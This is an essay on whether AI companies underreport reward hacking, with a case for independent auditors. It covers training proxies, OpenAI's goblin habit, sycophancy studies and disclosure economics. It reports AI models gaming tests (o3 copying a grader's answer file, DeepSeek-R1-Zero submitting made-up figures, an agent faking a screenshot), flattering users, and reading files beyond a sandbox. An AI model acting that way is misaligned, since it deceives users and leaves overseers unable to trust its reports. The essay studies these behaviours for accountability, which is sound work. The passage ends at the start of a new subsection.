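# Why AI companies may underreport reward hacking, and the case for independent auditors

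## What reward hacking is and who gets to see it

Reward hacking occurs when an AI model earns a high score in a way that its designers did not intend and would not approve. The score comes from a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot easily measure. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passed unit tests (short automatic checks on a piece of code), which stand in for working software. In one early case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect powerups and never finished the race. In another, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that it looked to a human observer as if it were gripping the ball.

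The models now in question are commercial products. The company that trains a model (its developer) is normally the first to see it reward hack, and often the only party with the records needed to explain why. The developer also has a product incentive, meaning that it gains or loses depending on how well the product sells or scores. People disagree about whether this incentive leads companies to disclose less than they could. That question bears on proposals for outside checks on AI companies, such as the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

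### How a reward shapes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model is trained. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. They then fine-tune it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Next, they use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates each response using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more probable and the lower-rated ones less so. This process repeats over many prompts.

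OpenAI mentions signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behavior, and for whether users like them. It also stresses that the relative weights matter. In the simplest version, if a response gets ratings r₁, …, rₙ on n signals with weights w₁, …, wₙ, its overall reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

and the update depends on R alone. What people actually wanted does not appear in the formula except through the r's, and every r is a proxy. So if some trick raises R, training makes the trick more probable, exactly as it would a real improvement. Rogero calls this almost tautological, but there is some direct evidence too. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested what OpenAI's o3 model does when human instructions conflict with the preferences of the grading algorithm. By Rogero's summary, o3 favored the grader, and did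 so increasingly as training went on.

This can happen without reinforcement learning. Researchers found that a model trained on labeled chest scans to detect pneumonia had learned to recognize scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### The goblins

The best documented harmless case comes from OpenAI. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the pattern to a single reward signal.

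In November 2025, after users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, OpenAI staff looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look especially alarming, and staff did not pursue it until GPT-5.4, when the mentions became hard to miss. They then sorted ChatGPT's traffic by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

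OpenAI had trained that personality with its own reward signal, meant to encourage a playful and nerdy style. Staff compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the signal tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. Although nobody had asked for goblins, mentioning them was an easy way to score well on a measure of nerdiness.

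The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was on, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's outputs were also used to fine-tune later models, which could have spread the habit from one generation to the next. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, against talking about creatures. OpenAI explained the behavior after Wired reported on that instruction, as Roth notes in *OpenAI talks about not talking about goblins*.

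Users noticed the symptom, and anyone who had installed Codex had the instruction in a file on their computer. But they could not find the cause without the training outputs and their reward scores, the fine-tuning data, and the production traffic broken down by personality. OpenAI held all of this data.

### Pleasing and cheating

The goblins were harmless, but researchers worry about two other kinds of reward hacking, sycophancy and cheating. Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them, and it counts as reward hacking when the proxy is user approval. The best-known example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Cheating is getting credit for a task or a test without doing the work.

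*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes two typical episodes of cheating. In the first, o3 had to extract certain record IDs from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. It listed the folder, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them out in two steps. In the second, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted made-up figures with an empty file. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

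This sort of cheating leaves traces, such as a file that the model should not have read, but sycophancy usually doesn't. Any one flattering answer may be defensible, and the user may well have given it a thumbs-up. As with the goblins, the pattern is visible only across many conversations or in a comparison between versions of the model.

How often models cheat in 2026 depends heavily on who designs the test and how. In a recent comparison by the security company Gray Swan, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs across seven frontier agents, and prompts that stressed valid results lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The problem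 looks milder in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring or review in about the same share.

The rate of reward hacking depends a good deal on task difficulty. When Thaman made tasks longer to complete honestly but left the available shortcuts unchanged, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models in the study. Two of those models had scored zero on the standard tasks, though their increases were too small to be statistically significant individually. A developer that tests mostly on easy tasks can therefore publish a low rate in good faith.

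Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR documented 44 incidents of overreach or deception. In one, an agent faked a screenshot of a web app and offered it as evidence that the task was complete. METR also found cheating in 16% of the successful runs on its hardest tasks.

Even a low rate of reward hacking would matter if learning to cheat changed the rest of a model's behavior, and there is evidence that it can. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. As Rogero summarizes it, learning to reward hack drastically raised the rates of other unintended behavior, including deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further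 training on human feedback removed the problem from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so someone who judges a model by chatting with it could miss the problem. It worked better to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that the training did not reinforce disobedience. Why this helps is poorly understood, and the method has known gaps. These experiments do not show that any product on sale behaves this way. METR, an evaluator, writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents routinely deceived or overreached to get through hard tasks, but that it knows of none, outside artificial scenarios, that took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

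### Who holds the evidence

The table lists the kinds of record used in the goblin inquiry and the others relevant to reward hacking, with what an outsider can normally see of each. An A/B test (third row) gives two versions of a product to different users and compares what the users do. Engagement means how often and how long people use the product.

| Record | What it can show | What outsiders normally see |
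|---|---|---|
| Training runs: the model's attempts, reasoning and scores | Cheating that earned a reward | The developer's summary, if it writes one |
| Reward signals, their weights, fine-tuning data | Why a habit arose | Very little; OpenAI described one signal in the goblin case |
| A/B test results | Whether approval or engagement rose along with a bad habit | Nothing, unless the company reports it |
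| Monitoring logs from customers' and employees' use | How often the behavior occurs in real work | Customers see their own sessions; outside testers see extracts by agreement |
| Launch decisions | What staff knew, and who objected | The company's own account afterwards, if any |
| The released model | Behavior on any test an outsider can devise | The outputs, but often not the full reasoning |

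The last row matters more than it may seem. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found, without training records, that every model it checked sometimes attempted to cheat. But it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of part of its analysis. Asking the models was not an adequate substitute because they did not consistently admit to cheating.

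Access by agreement tends to be narrow. When METR wanted to know whether o3's hidden reasoning matched its visible cheating, it wrote an automatic classifier, which OpenAI ran over 2,752 of METR's own past queries. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that OpenAI then gave METR 25 of them, the 15 most suspicious and 10 chosen at random, which were enough to confirm the match. METR thought the arrangement promising because it lets a developer offer some outside assurance without exposing much of its intellectual property.

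Developers do not see everything either. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some of the company's training environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that the guessing spread to other environments. Anthropic found this in its own training data, which no outsider could have checked. The card also reports that an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files beyond its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, behavior that Anthropic's internal evaluations had missed.

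### Three forms of underreporting

Underreporting reward hacking means disclosing less of it than occurs. This can happen without anyone lying or even intending it. A company may not measure the problem, may measure it but not publish the results, or may publish them selectively or in softened terms.

Not measuring is the hardest form to catch, because the other two leave a record that somebody can compare with the published text. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally but had no launch test for it, so it had no bad score to withhold. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company weighed their remarks against good test results and launched anyway. An outsider with complete access could have learned of those remarks but would have found no launch test result for sycophancy. They would have had to ask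 which tests the company could have run and did not.

Anthropic has tried a comparison of this kind on itself. It gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to look for misstatements and omissions in a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section. The review described the draft as accurate and candid, with reservations that "concern selection rather than accuracy". For example, the draft covered two further observations of worrying behavior only in aggregate, and its list of blind spots left out some that staff had identified. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe the two observations and considered them less concerning than the incident it did report. A review by the company's own model is weak assurance, although readers know of these omissions only because Anthropic published it.

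Companies can soften their findings to varying degrees. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave results from a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Nothing in the announcement was false, and OpenAI supplied the caution itself, but people who read only the announcement saw the 0% result without that caution.

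### Testers, evaluators and auditors

Most testing happens inside the companies; Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. Evaluators, such as METR and the AI Security Institute, are outside bodies that test a model or investigate an incident, usually by agreement with the developer. Embedded evaluators are evaluator staff who work inside the company with some of the access an employee has. An auditor uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard. An evaluator can establish that a model cheats, but it takes something like an auditor to establish whether the company knew and whether what it published matches its files.

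The closest approach to an audit across several companies so far is a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. None of the companies could veto the public report, but each had a redaction right, the power to remove material from an outsider's report before publication, and could have left partway through without the public finding out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR depends on good relations with the companies, and that in some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability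 and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

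## Why a company may gain by measuring little and saying little

METR's dependence on the goodwill of the companies it examined matters only if those companies stand to lose from candor. The argument that they do, and that somebody else should therefore do the measuring, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The number that revenue follows also rises when the model reward hacks.
2. The company sees the evidence first, and often alone.
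3. Reporting the evidence costs the company something.
4. Readers cannot tell whether a silent company has found nothing, found something bad, or never looked.
5. So someone who gains nothing from the product has to do the measuring.

Any of the premises could be false for a given company or a given kind of reward hacking. The records described in the last section support the claim about who sees the evidence, though outsiders occasionally catch something that the company missed. The premises also don't strictly require an outside measurer. A law that required companies to measure reward hacking and publish the results might work as well, provided that someone could check whether they had complied.

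### Whether people reward flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, not only their factual claims. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model flatters the user by contradicting what they said.

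To measure how common this is, the team first put 11,587 prompts to 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used another language model to count how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. For one set of prompts, the team chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had voted all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, so these rates are a poor guide to products on sale in late 2026.

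Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it, in a warm or a machine-like tone. The second followed much the same procedure with 801 people, but the team told some of them that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that the team had set up to be sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. A preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the first and third experiments, and the version published in *Science* added the second.

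People who received the flattering replies felt more convinced they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by up to 62% in the imagined disputes. They were 10% to 28% less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that a company cannot count on users to complain.

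The 13% figure bears most directly on the premise about revenue, but it has some gaps. It compares a model that endorses the user with one that disapproves, with no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. A developer choosing between slightly more and slightly less flattery presumably faces a smaller difference. The figure also measures what people intended just after a conversation, and someone who loses a friend by following bad advice may think less of the model a month later.

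Cheng and colleagues write that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy because it encourages adoption and engagement. The inference is reasonable, but their experiments studied users, not developers. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering is closer to a test of this inference in a real product.

### Where the money comes from

Approval and return visits matter commercially only to the extent that they bring in money. OpenAI has four main sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, business products, usage fees from developers, and advertising. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and shows them to free users and Go subscribers, who together make up most of its users, according to StartupCafe's *ChatGPT, jucător pe piața de publicitate online*. By the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, ads were bringing in revenue at a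 rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which also reported that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users.

Advertising is the revenue source most closely tied to engagement, since every further conversation is another place to put an ad. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but even if that is true, the company still gains when people use the product longer and more often. Ad revenue is small so far. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI's total revenue at a rate of nearly $50 billion a year, so ads bring in about a fiftieth of the total, or roughly a dollar per weekly user per year. That share may well grow, since OpenAI plans to take ads into new markets and formats.

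Subscription revenue is less closely tied to engagement. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who sends twice as many messages pays no more and costs more to serve. The company wants that subscriber to renew, and the willingness to return that Cheng and colleagues measured is probably a fair proxy for renewal.

Business customers often pay by use, so their payments also rise with activity. But they want work done, such as repairing a database, and flattery does little to help with that. Cheating doesn't obviously increase the bill either. Copying the grader's answers took o3 fewer steps than doing the task, so a customer paying by use would probably have paid less, and the seller would have risked the customer noticing the cheating.

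Anthropic depends on such customers more than OpenAI does. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over rivals largely to an early focus on businesses. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, citing an amended stock-market filing, reports that at the end of September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including around 250 that had brought in at least $10 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. A company growing in this way has a lot to lose if its customers come to distrust the work.

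The premise about revenue holds well for advertising and fairly well for subscriptions, where the hack is sycophancy. For business sales, it is weak if the metric is engagement but stronger if the metric is a public test score, because buyers consult such scores and a model can raise them by cheating.

### What reporting costs

A company files a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic's prospectus includes a warning that perceptions of manipulation by its models could lead to public concern, regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, whether or not any real harm occurs. If that is right, a company that publishes a measured rate of manipulation may face these consequences even when nobody has been hurt.

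A report that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives some idea of how disclosure can hurt a company. Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Most coverage led with the new risk rating, but The Next Web's headline was "Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off". Outsiders would probably not have learned about the filters if Anthropic had kept quiet.

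How much disclosure hurts a company also depends on what its competitors disclose. Suppose one developer publishes a sycophancy rate of 30% and its main rival publishes nothing. If readers assume that the rival is about average, the developer may look worse than the rival even if the rival's model flatters people twice as often. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied whether readers would be this trusting.

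### What silence ought to tell a reader

The classic answer is that a company would not gain by saying little, because a rational buyer should take a seller's silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman showed why in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Milgrom in *Good news and bad news* (1981). In Milgrom's model, buyers expect that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavorable.

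Suppose the quality of companies' models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, where 100 means a model never cheats. Each company knows its own score and wants readers to think as well of it as possible. If every company stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 50. Any company scoring above 50 would then do better to publish its score. The remaining silent companies would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. The silent group's average would fall to 12.5, and the process would repeat until all but the very worst companies had published, even with no law requiring it.

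This unraveling, as economists call it, happens only if companies tell the truth when they disclose something and publishing costs them nothing. Readers must also know that the company has a score, and draw the right conclusion when it doesn't publish it.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. One theory drops the assumption that outsiders know whether the manager has any information. A silent company may then be hiding a bad result or may have no result, and readers cannot tell which. A reader who took OpenAI's silence about sycophancy before April 2025 for a hidden bad score would have been wrong, because the company had no launch test for it.

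To see how much cover this gives, let q be the probability that a company has measured. Companies that have measured publish if their score is above some threshold x, written as a fraction of 100, and otherwise say nothing. A silent company is then one of two types. With probability 1 − q it has not measured, and its expected quality is 1/2. With probability qx it has measured and found a score below x, and its expected quality is x/2. Readers who know all this will value a silent company at

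[(1 − q)/2 + qx²/2] / [(1 − q) + qx]

A company whose score is exactly x must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this expression has to equal x. Rearranging gives

qx²/2 + (1 − q)x − (1 − q)/2 = 0

which has the solution x = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q. It turns out that s is also the share of all companies that stay silent.

| Probability that a company has measured (q) | Companies that measured stay silent below | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
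|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | none are silent |

A company that has measured and scored 30 would be valued at 30 if it published. At q = 0.5, it would be valued at 41 if it stayed silent, so it does. At q = 0.9, it would be valued at only 24 if it stayed silent, so it publishes. Silence helps the company at q = 0.5 because 71% of silent companies really have not measured, so a reader who assumed the worst of every silent company would usually be wrong.

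In this model, a company can gain by not testing, depending on the result it expects. Suppose it suspects that its model would score 20. Readers value the company at 41 whether it hides the result or never runs the test, but skipping the test saves money and leaves no record for a court or reporter to find. A company with no such suspicion should test, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. At q = 0.5, with readers' beliefs held fixed, this option raises its average valuation from 41 to about 59, before the cost of the test. So one would expect companies to test a lot where they hope to do well and little where they fear they would not.

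An auditor can stop a company from hiding behind the possibility that it never ran a test, without publishing the company's score. If the auditor certifies that the company ran the test, q is 1 for that company, and having no result to report can no longer explain its silence. Dye reaches a similar result in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, which models investors bidding for a firm. The more likely investors are to know whether the firm has received information, the lower the threshold below which it stays silent.

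That would be enough if publishing were free. But suppose publishing a score costs a company the equivalent of 10 points, through bad headlines or lawsuits. The company will then stay silent about any score below 20, even if everyone knows it has measured, because publishing a score of exactly 20 leaves it with 10, which is also the average of the silent companies. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) treats the cost of disclosure and doubt about what the manager knows as separate reasons for silence, and in its model too, managers disclose only sufficiently favorable news. Both reasons plausibly apply to a finding that a model cheats, since the finding can cost sales and outsiders rarely know whether anyone has looked. An auditor that may only confirm that a test took place addresses the doubt but not the cost. To address both, it must be able to publish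 the result.

### Whether readers are suspicious enough

All of this assumes that readers draw the right conclusions from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

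Even a few trusting readers give a company reason to stay silent about poor results. In the earlier case, everyone knows that the company has measured, and publication is free. If one reader in five still takes silence to mean average quality, and the company cares about its average valuation across all readers, it does best to stay silent when its quality is below about 17.

The finding about feedback probably matters most for AI. A business that runs a coding agent every day sees some of the faked results and can learn to distrust a seller who never mentions them. A person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister gets almost no such feedback. They don't learn what a less flattering model would have told them or, if the developer never publishes a sycophancy rate, what it left out. An article on VoxEU about the economics of disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers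 "to understand the sound of silence". Policymakers might do this by requiring companies to state which tests on a standard list they did and didn't run.

### Reasons to disclose

A company also has reasons to report reward hacking, and for some companies these may outweigh the reasons for silence. The strongest comes from business customers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's revenue is largely consumption-based, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A large customer that loses confidence can therefore cut its spending quickly while Anthropic still has to pay those costs, so Anthropic has good reason to find cheating early and train it out.

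But buyers punish the cheating they discover, and do not necessarily reward a seller for reporting it. This pushes companies to lower their rate of cheating and to publish the rate once it is low. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern, because the older model's bad figure appeared in the announcement of a model that had improved on it. Such comparisons are still useful, but published results will tend to cover problems that a company believes it has solved, and readers cannot infer much from them about other problems.

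Concern for its reputation can push a company either to disclose problems or to hide them. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and its business, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks in the filing. A company known for candor loses more than most if it is caught concealing a problem, but it also has more reputation to lose by disclosing bad results. Which effect is larger depends on how likely concealment is to be discovered, and an outside auditor would make discovery more likely.

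A reputation for safety can also help a company hire. The State of AI describes an employee, Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation and has since said that the work there is sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving. One recruit is weak evidence, but people who choose an employer for its safety work may object if it hides a finding, and they are well placed to know if it does.

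Companies also have a legal reason to measure and say little. The State of AI points out that a company is liable for what its prospectus tells people deciding whether to buy its stock. Anthropic gave 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, the IPO expert Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, which makes the length less remarkable.

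In a risk factor, a company can warn investors about what could go wrong without reporting a single measured rate. Risk factors are also written for investors, not users. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Liability can discourage companies from concealing faults, but it can also discourage them from measuring faults in the first place. Anthropic acknowledges that people may sue it over harm caused by its models, and a company that measured a fault and shipped the product anyway may be in a worse position in court than one that never measured it.

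Some companies also want governments to set binding rules for the whole industry. To make that case they need evidence that the dangers are real, and their own models' failures are the easiest evidence for them to get. Anthropic has a direct interest in what its competitors do because, as it told investors, a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. But this is a better reason to support disclosure by everyone than to disclose first, since a company that reports alone bears all the harm from doing so and shares the benefit with its rivals. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a similar position in the prospectus: Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will join the other proposed measures for slowing AI development only if the rest of the industry does.

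### The charge of exaggeration

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products for publicity, rather than underreport them. The State of AI argues that five years of talk about existential risk has done Anthropic very little harm and has set it apart from its competitors as the safety-conscious laboratory, so warning about the technology while building it faster has been commercially useful. A warning that a product could threaten humanity also implies that the product is very powerful. Anthropic's prospectus, a document meant to sell shares, uses the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

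TheZvi read the same prospectus and came to nearly the opposite view, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as prosaic, and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. The two critics disagree partly because they have different audiences in mind. A company may have reason to sound alarmed to legislators or prospective staff and calm to investors.

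Even if the charge of exaggeration is correct, it is weak evidence against the argument about reward hacking, because it concerns dramatic claims about what future systems might do. Sycophancy and cheating are present defects that make a product look worse without making it look more powerful, so a company could talk too much about extinction and too little about how often its chatbot sides with people who are in the wrong. The unflattering details that companies have published are stronger evidence against the underreporting argument. Anthropic's admissions about the guessed login credentials and the bioweapon filters are poor advertising, and it could probably have said nothing about either.

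## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI has also volunteered unflattering details, most notably about ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025. It published two explanations in the week after the launch. In November 2025, The New York Times published an investigation for which it interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Readers can therefore compare the company's account of a reward hack with what its staff told reporters.

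### OpenAI's two explanations

In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not mention an A/B test or the doubts of some of its own testers. OpenAI described both on May 2 in a second, much fuller explanation.

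GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers updated it by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

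Changes that are harmless alone can make a model flattering when combined. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Honest answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
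| 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The honest answer still scores higher if the only change is adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or if the only change is weakening the primary signal. When both changes are made, the flattering answer scores higher. An engineer who tested each change separately would have seen nothing wrong.

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the few users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some experienced staff who had talked with the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks", thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discourage sycophancy, and the company was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model echoes the user, but this research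 was not yet part of its launch process. OpenAI launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, in response to the model's behavior, OpenAI had changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had lacked detail. It promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good, and to publish known limitations with future updates.

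Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI had publicly committed to "rigorous measurement" but had not tested the update for sycophancy before launch. The comparison is fair, but OpenAI itself disclosed this within a week of the launch.

### What employees told the Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI engineers built many candidates for the update and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The version OpenAI chose, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

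Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that tracking usage was controversial when OpenAI began doing it in early 2023, because researchers cared about impressive demonstrations and did not see why it mattered whether people used them. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important metric. OpenAI had listed usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but it reported only that users liked HH. It softened its account by leaving out the return rate, the finding most closely tied to revenue. This omission does not show that OpenAI launched HH because of the return rate, since users also preferred HH's answers and neither account gives the size of either effect.

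The accounts conflict most over what staff warned about. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, since some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be literally true if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but nobody recorded it as a formal test finding. Even so, OpenAI described a vaguer warning than these employees remember. The Slack messages and their dates would probably resolve the conflict.

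The version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update that staff called GG, also had a problem. Both of OpenAI's explanations described it as more balanced, which was true compared with HH. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI softened its formal account on this point, but this was hardly concealment, since Altman had posted the less flattering account himself.

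Altman and other leaders had received another warning in March, when people began emailing them about extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Neither explanation of the update mentioned the emails. However, a handful of strange messages doesn't show how often such conversations occurred, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the company had counted them and withheld the number.

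OpenAI's lack of a launch test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so difficulty doesn't explain why OpenAI still lacked one three years later. OpenAI was already working on such tests and sped up the work after HH. It may have given the work a low priority until then, or it may have wanted to avoid a bad score. Both would have looked much the same from outside, and the interviews don't show which explanation is right.

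### What OpenAI knew about emotional use

OpenAI had already studied whether people become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, a related problem. In the fall of 2024 its researchers worked with the MIT Media Lab on two studies and published the results in March 2025, about a month before HH.

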